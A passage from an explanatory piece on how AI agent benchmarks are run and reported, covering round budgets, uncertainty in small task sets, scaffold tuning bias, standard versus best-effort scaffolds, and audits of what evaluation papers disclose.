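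The budget experiment tested only lower round limits than usual. It shows that ten rounds are too few, but not that the usual 25 to 55 are enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 35.9 rounds on average, close to the average limit of 38, so many of its failed runs probably ended because it ran out of rounds, and a higher limit could raise its score.

Shu and colleagues repeated the 35-task test three times with Gemini, which solved 19 tasks each time. Even so, the approximate 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks is 38 to 70%. Gemini's seven-point lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 on the full set could also be due to chance.

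Their efficiency measure makes the teams look more wasteful than they were, because it counts every action in a failed task as useless. By this measure, less than a third of actions were useful even for Gemini, but in the tasks Gemini solved, 61% of actions contributed to the result.

### When tuning goes too far

A long search for a better set-up can make a model look stronger than it is, as CooperBench found when a 60% result on ten tasks fell to 40% on twenty. Scoring the chosen set-up once on new tasks removes this bias.

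Held-out tasks don't show whether the tuned set-up resembles ordinary use. A scaffold that took experts months to build may improve an agent, but most users will never have it. The AI Security Institute makes a similar point about malicious users, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. So the best score an expert team can get is a poor estimate of what a novice could do, though it is relevant to a well-funded group.

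Tuning can also shift work from the model to the scaffold's designer. Zhang and colleagues propose a map of each important decision, such as whether to retry a failed request, and whether the model or the scaffold makes it. Their automated method for drafting such maps from a scaffold's code classified 13 or 14 of 15 decisions correctly in each of three test runs. For a team of agents, the map would also need to cover who divides the work, decides the order of turns and resolves conflicts.

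### A standard scaffold, a best-effort scaffold or both

A standard scaffold gives every model the same program and prompts, which makes tests easy to rerun and progress easy to track. But it can still favour some models. SWE-Lego, for example, beat the Nebius model in OpenHands and lost badly to it in OpenCode.

A best-effort scaffold brings the score closer to what a model can do, which matters most when people would take a low score as reassurance about a danger. But the score then also depends on the evaluators' skill and patience. The NAAIMES guidance allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, but says the scoring should always stay the same.

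Reporting both the standard-scaffold and best-effort scores on the same held-out tasks is the most informative option, though it costs more. If the two scores differ greatly, the standard ranking may depend on the scaffold. A small difference is reassuring only if evaluators searched thoroughly for a better scaffold, so the report should also state how much time and money they spent on tuning. If evaluators can run only one, the standard scaffold is better for comparing models and the best-effort scaffold is better for assessing dangerous abilities. To predict ordinary performance, they should use the scaffold that people will actually use, with its normal budget.

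Readers need details of the set-up, which published work often omits, to interpret any of these scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark version, scaffold, model settings, cost and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or fully specified the scaffold and test environment.

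Leaving out the scaffold category, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, would reduce the agent papers' average to about 0.36. The category therefore raises the average, contrary to what Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest, so the low scores for cost and failure reporting matter more. One person did the scoring, in a single pass. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that use them may disclose more.

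Sometimes a low score reflects an old model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers evaluating AI in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the best model tested with the best one available at the time of the test, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

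The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers did not say when they ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, and other assumptions gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. The audit doesn't show that newer models would have changed any paper's conclusion.

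The researchers could read the full text of 4,766 papers. Of the 3,052 whose disclosures they could fully assess, only 36 (about 1.2%) reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. Papers rarely described scaffolding or multi-agent designs.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that the scaffold automatically record its settings after each run, and they provide small code changes that do this for two open-source programs. For a team test, the record should also include the rules for sending messages, each agent's share of the budget and the method for combining the agents' work.
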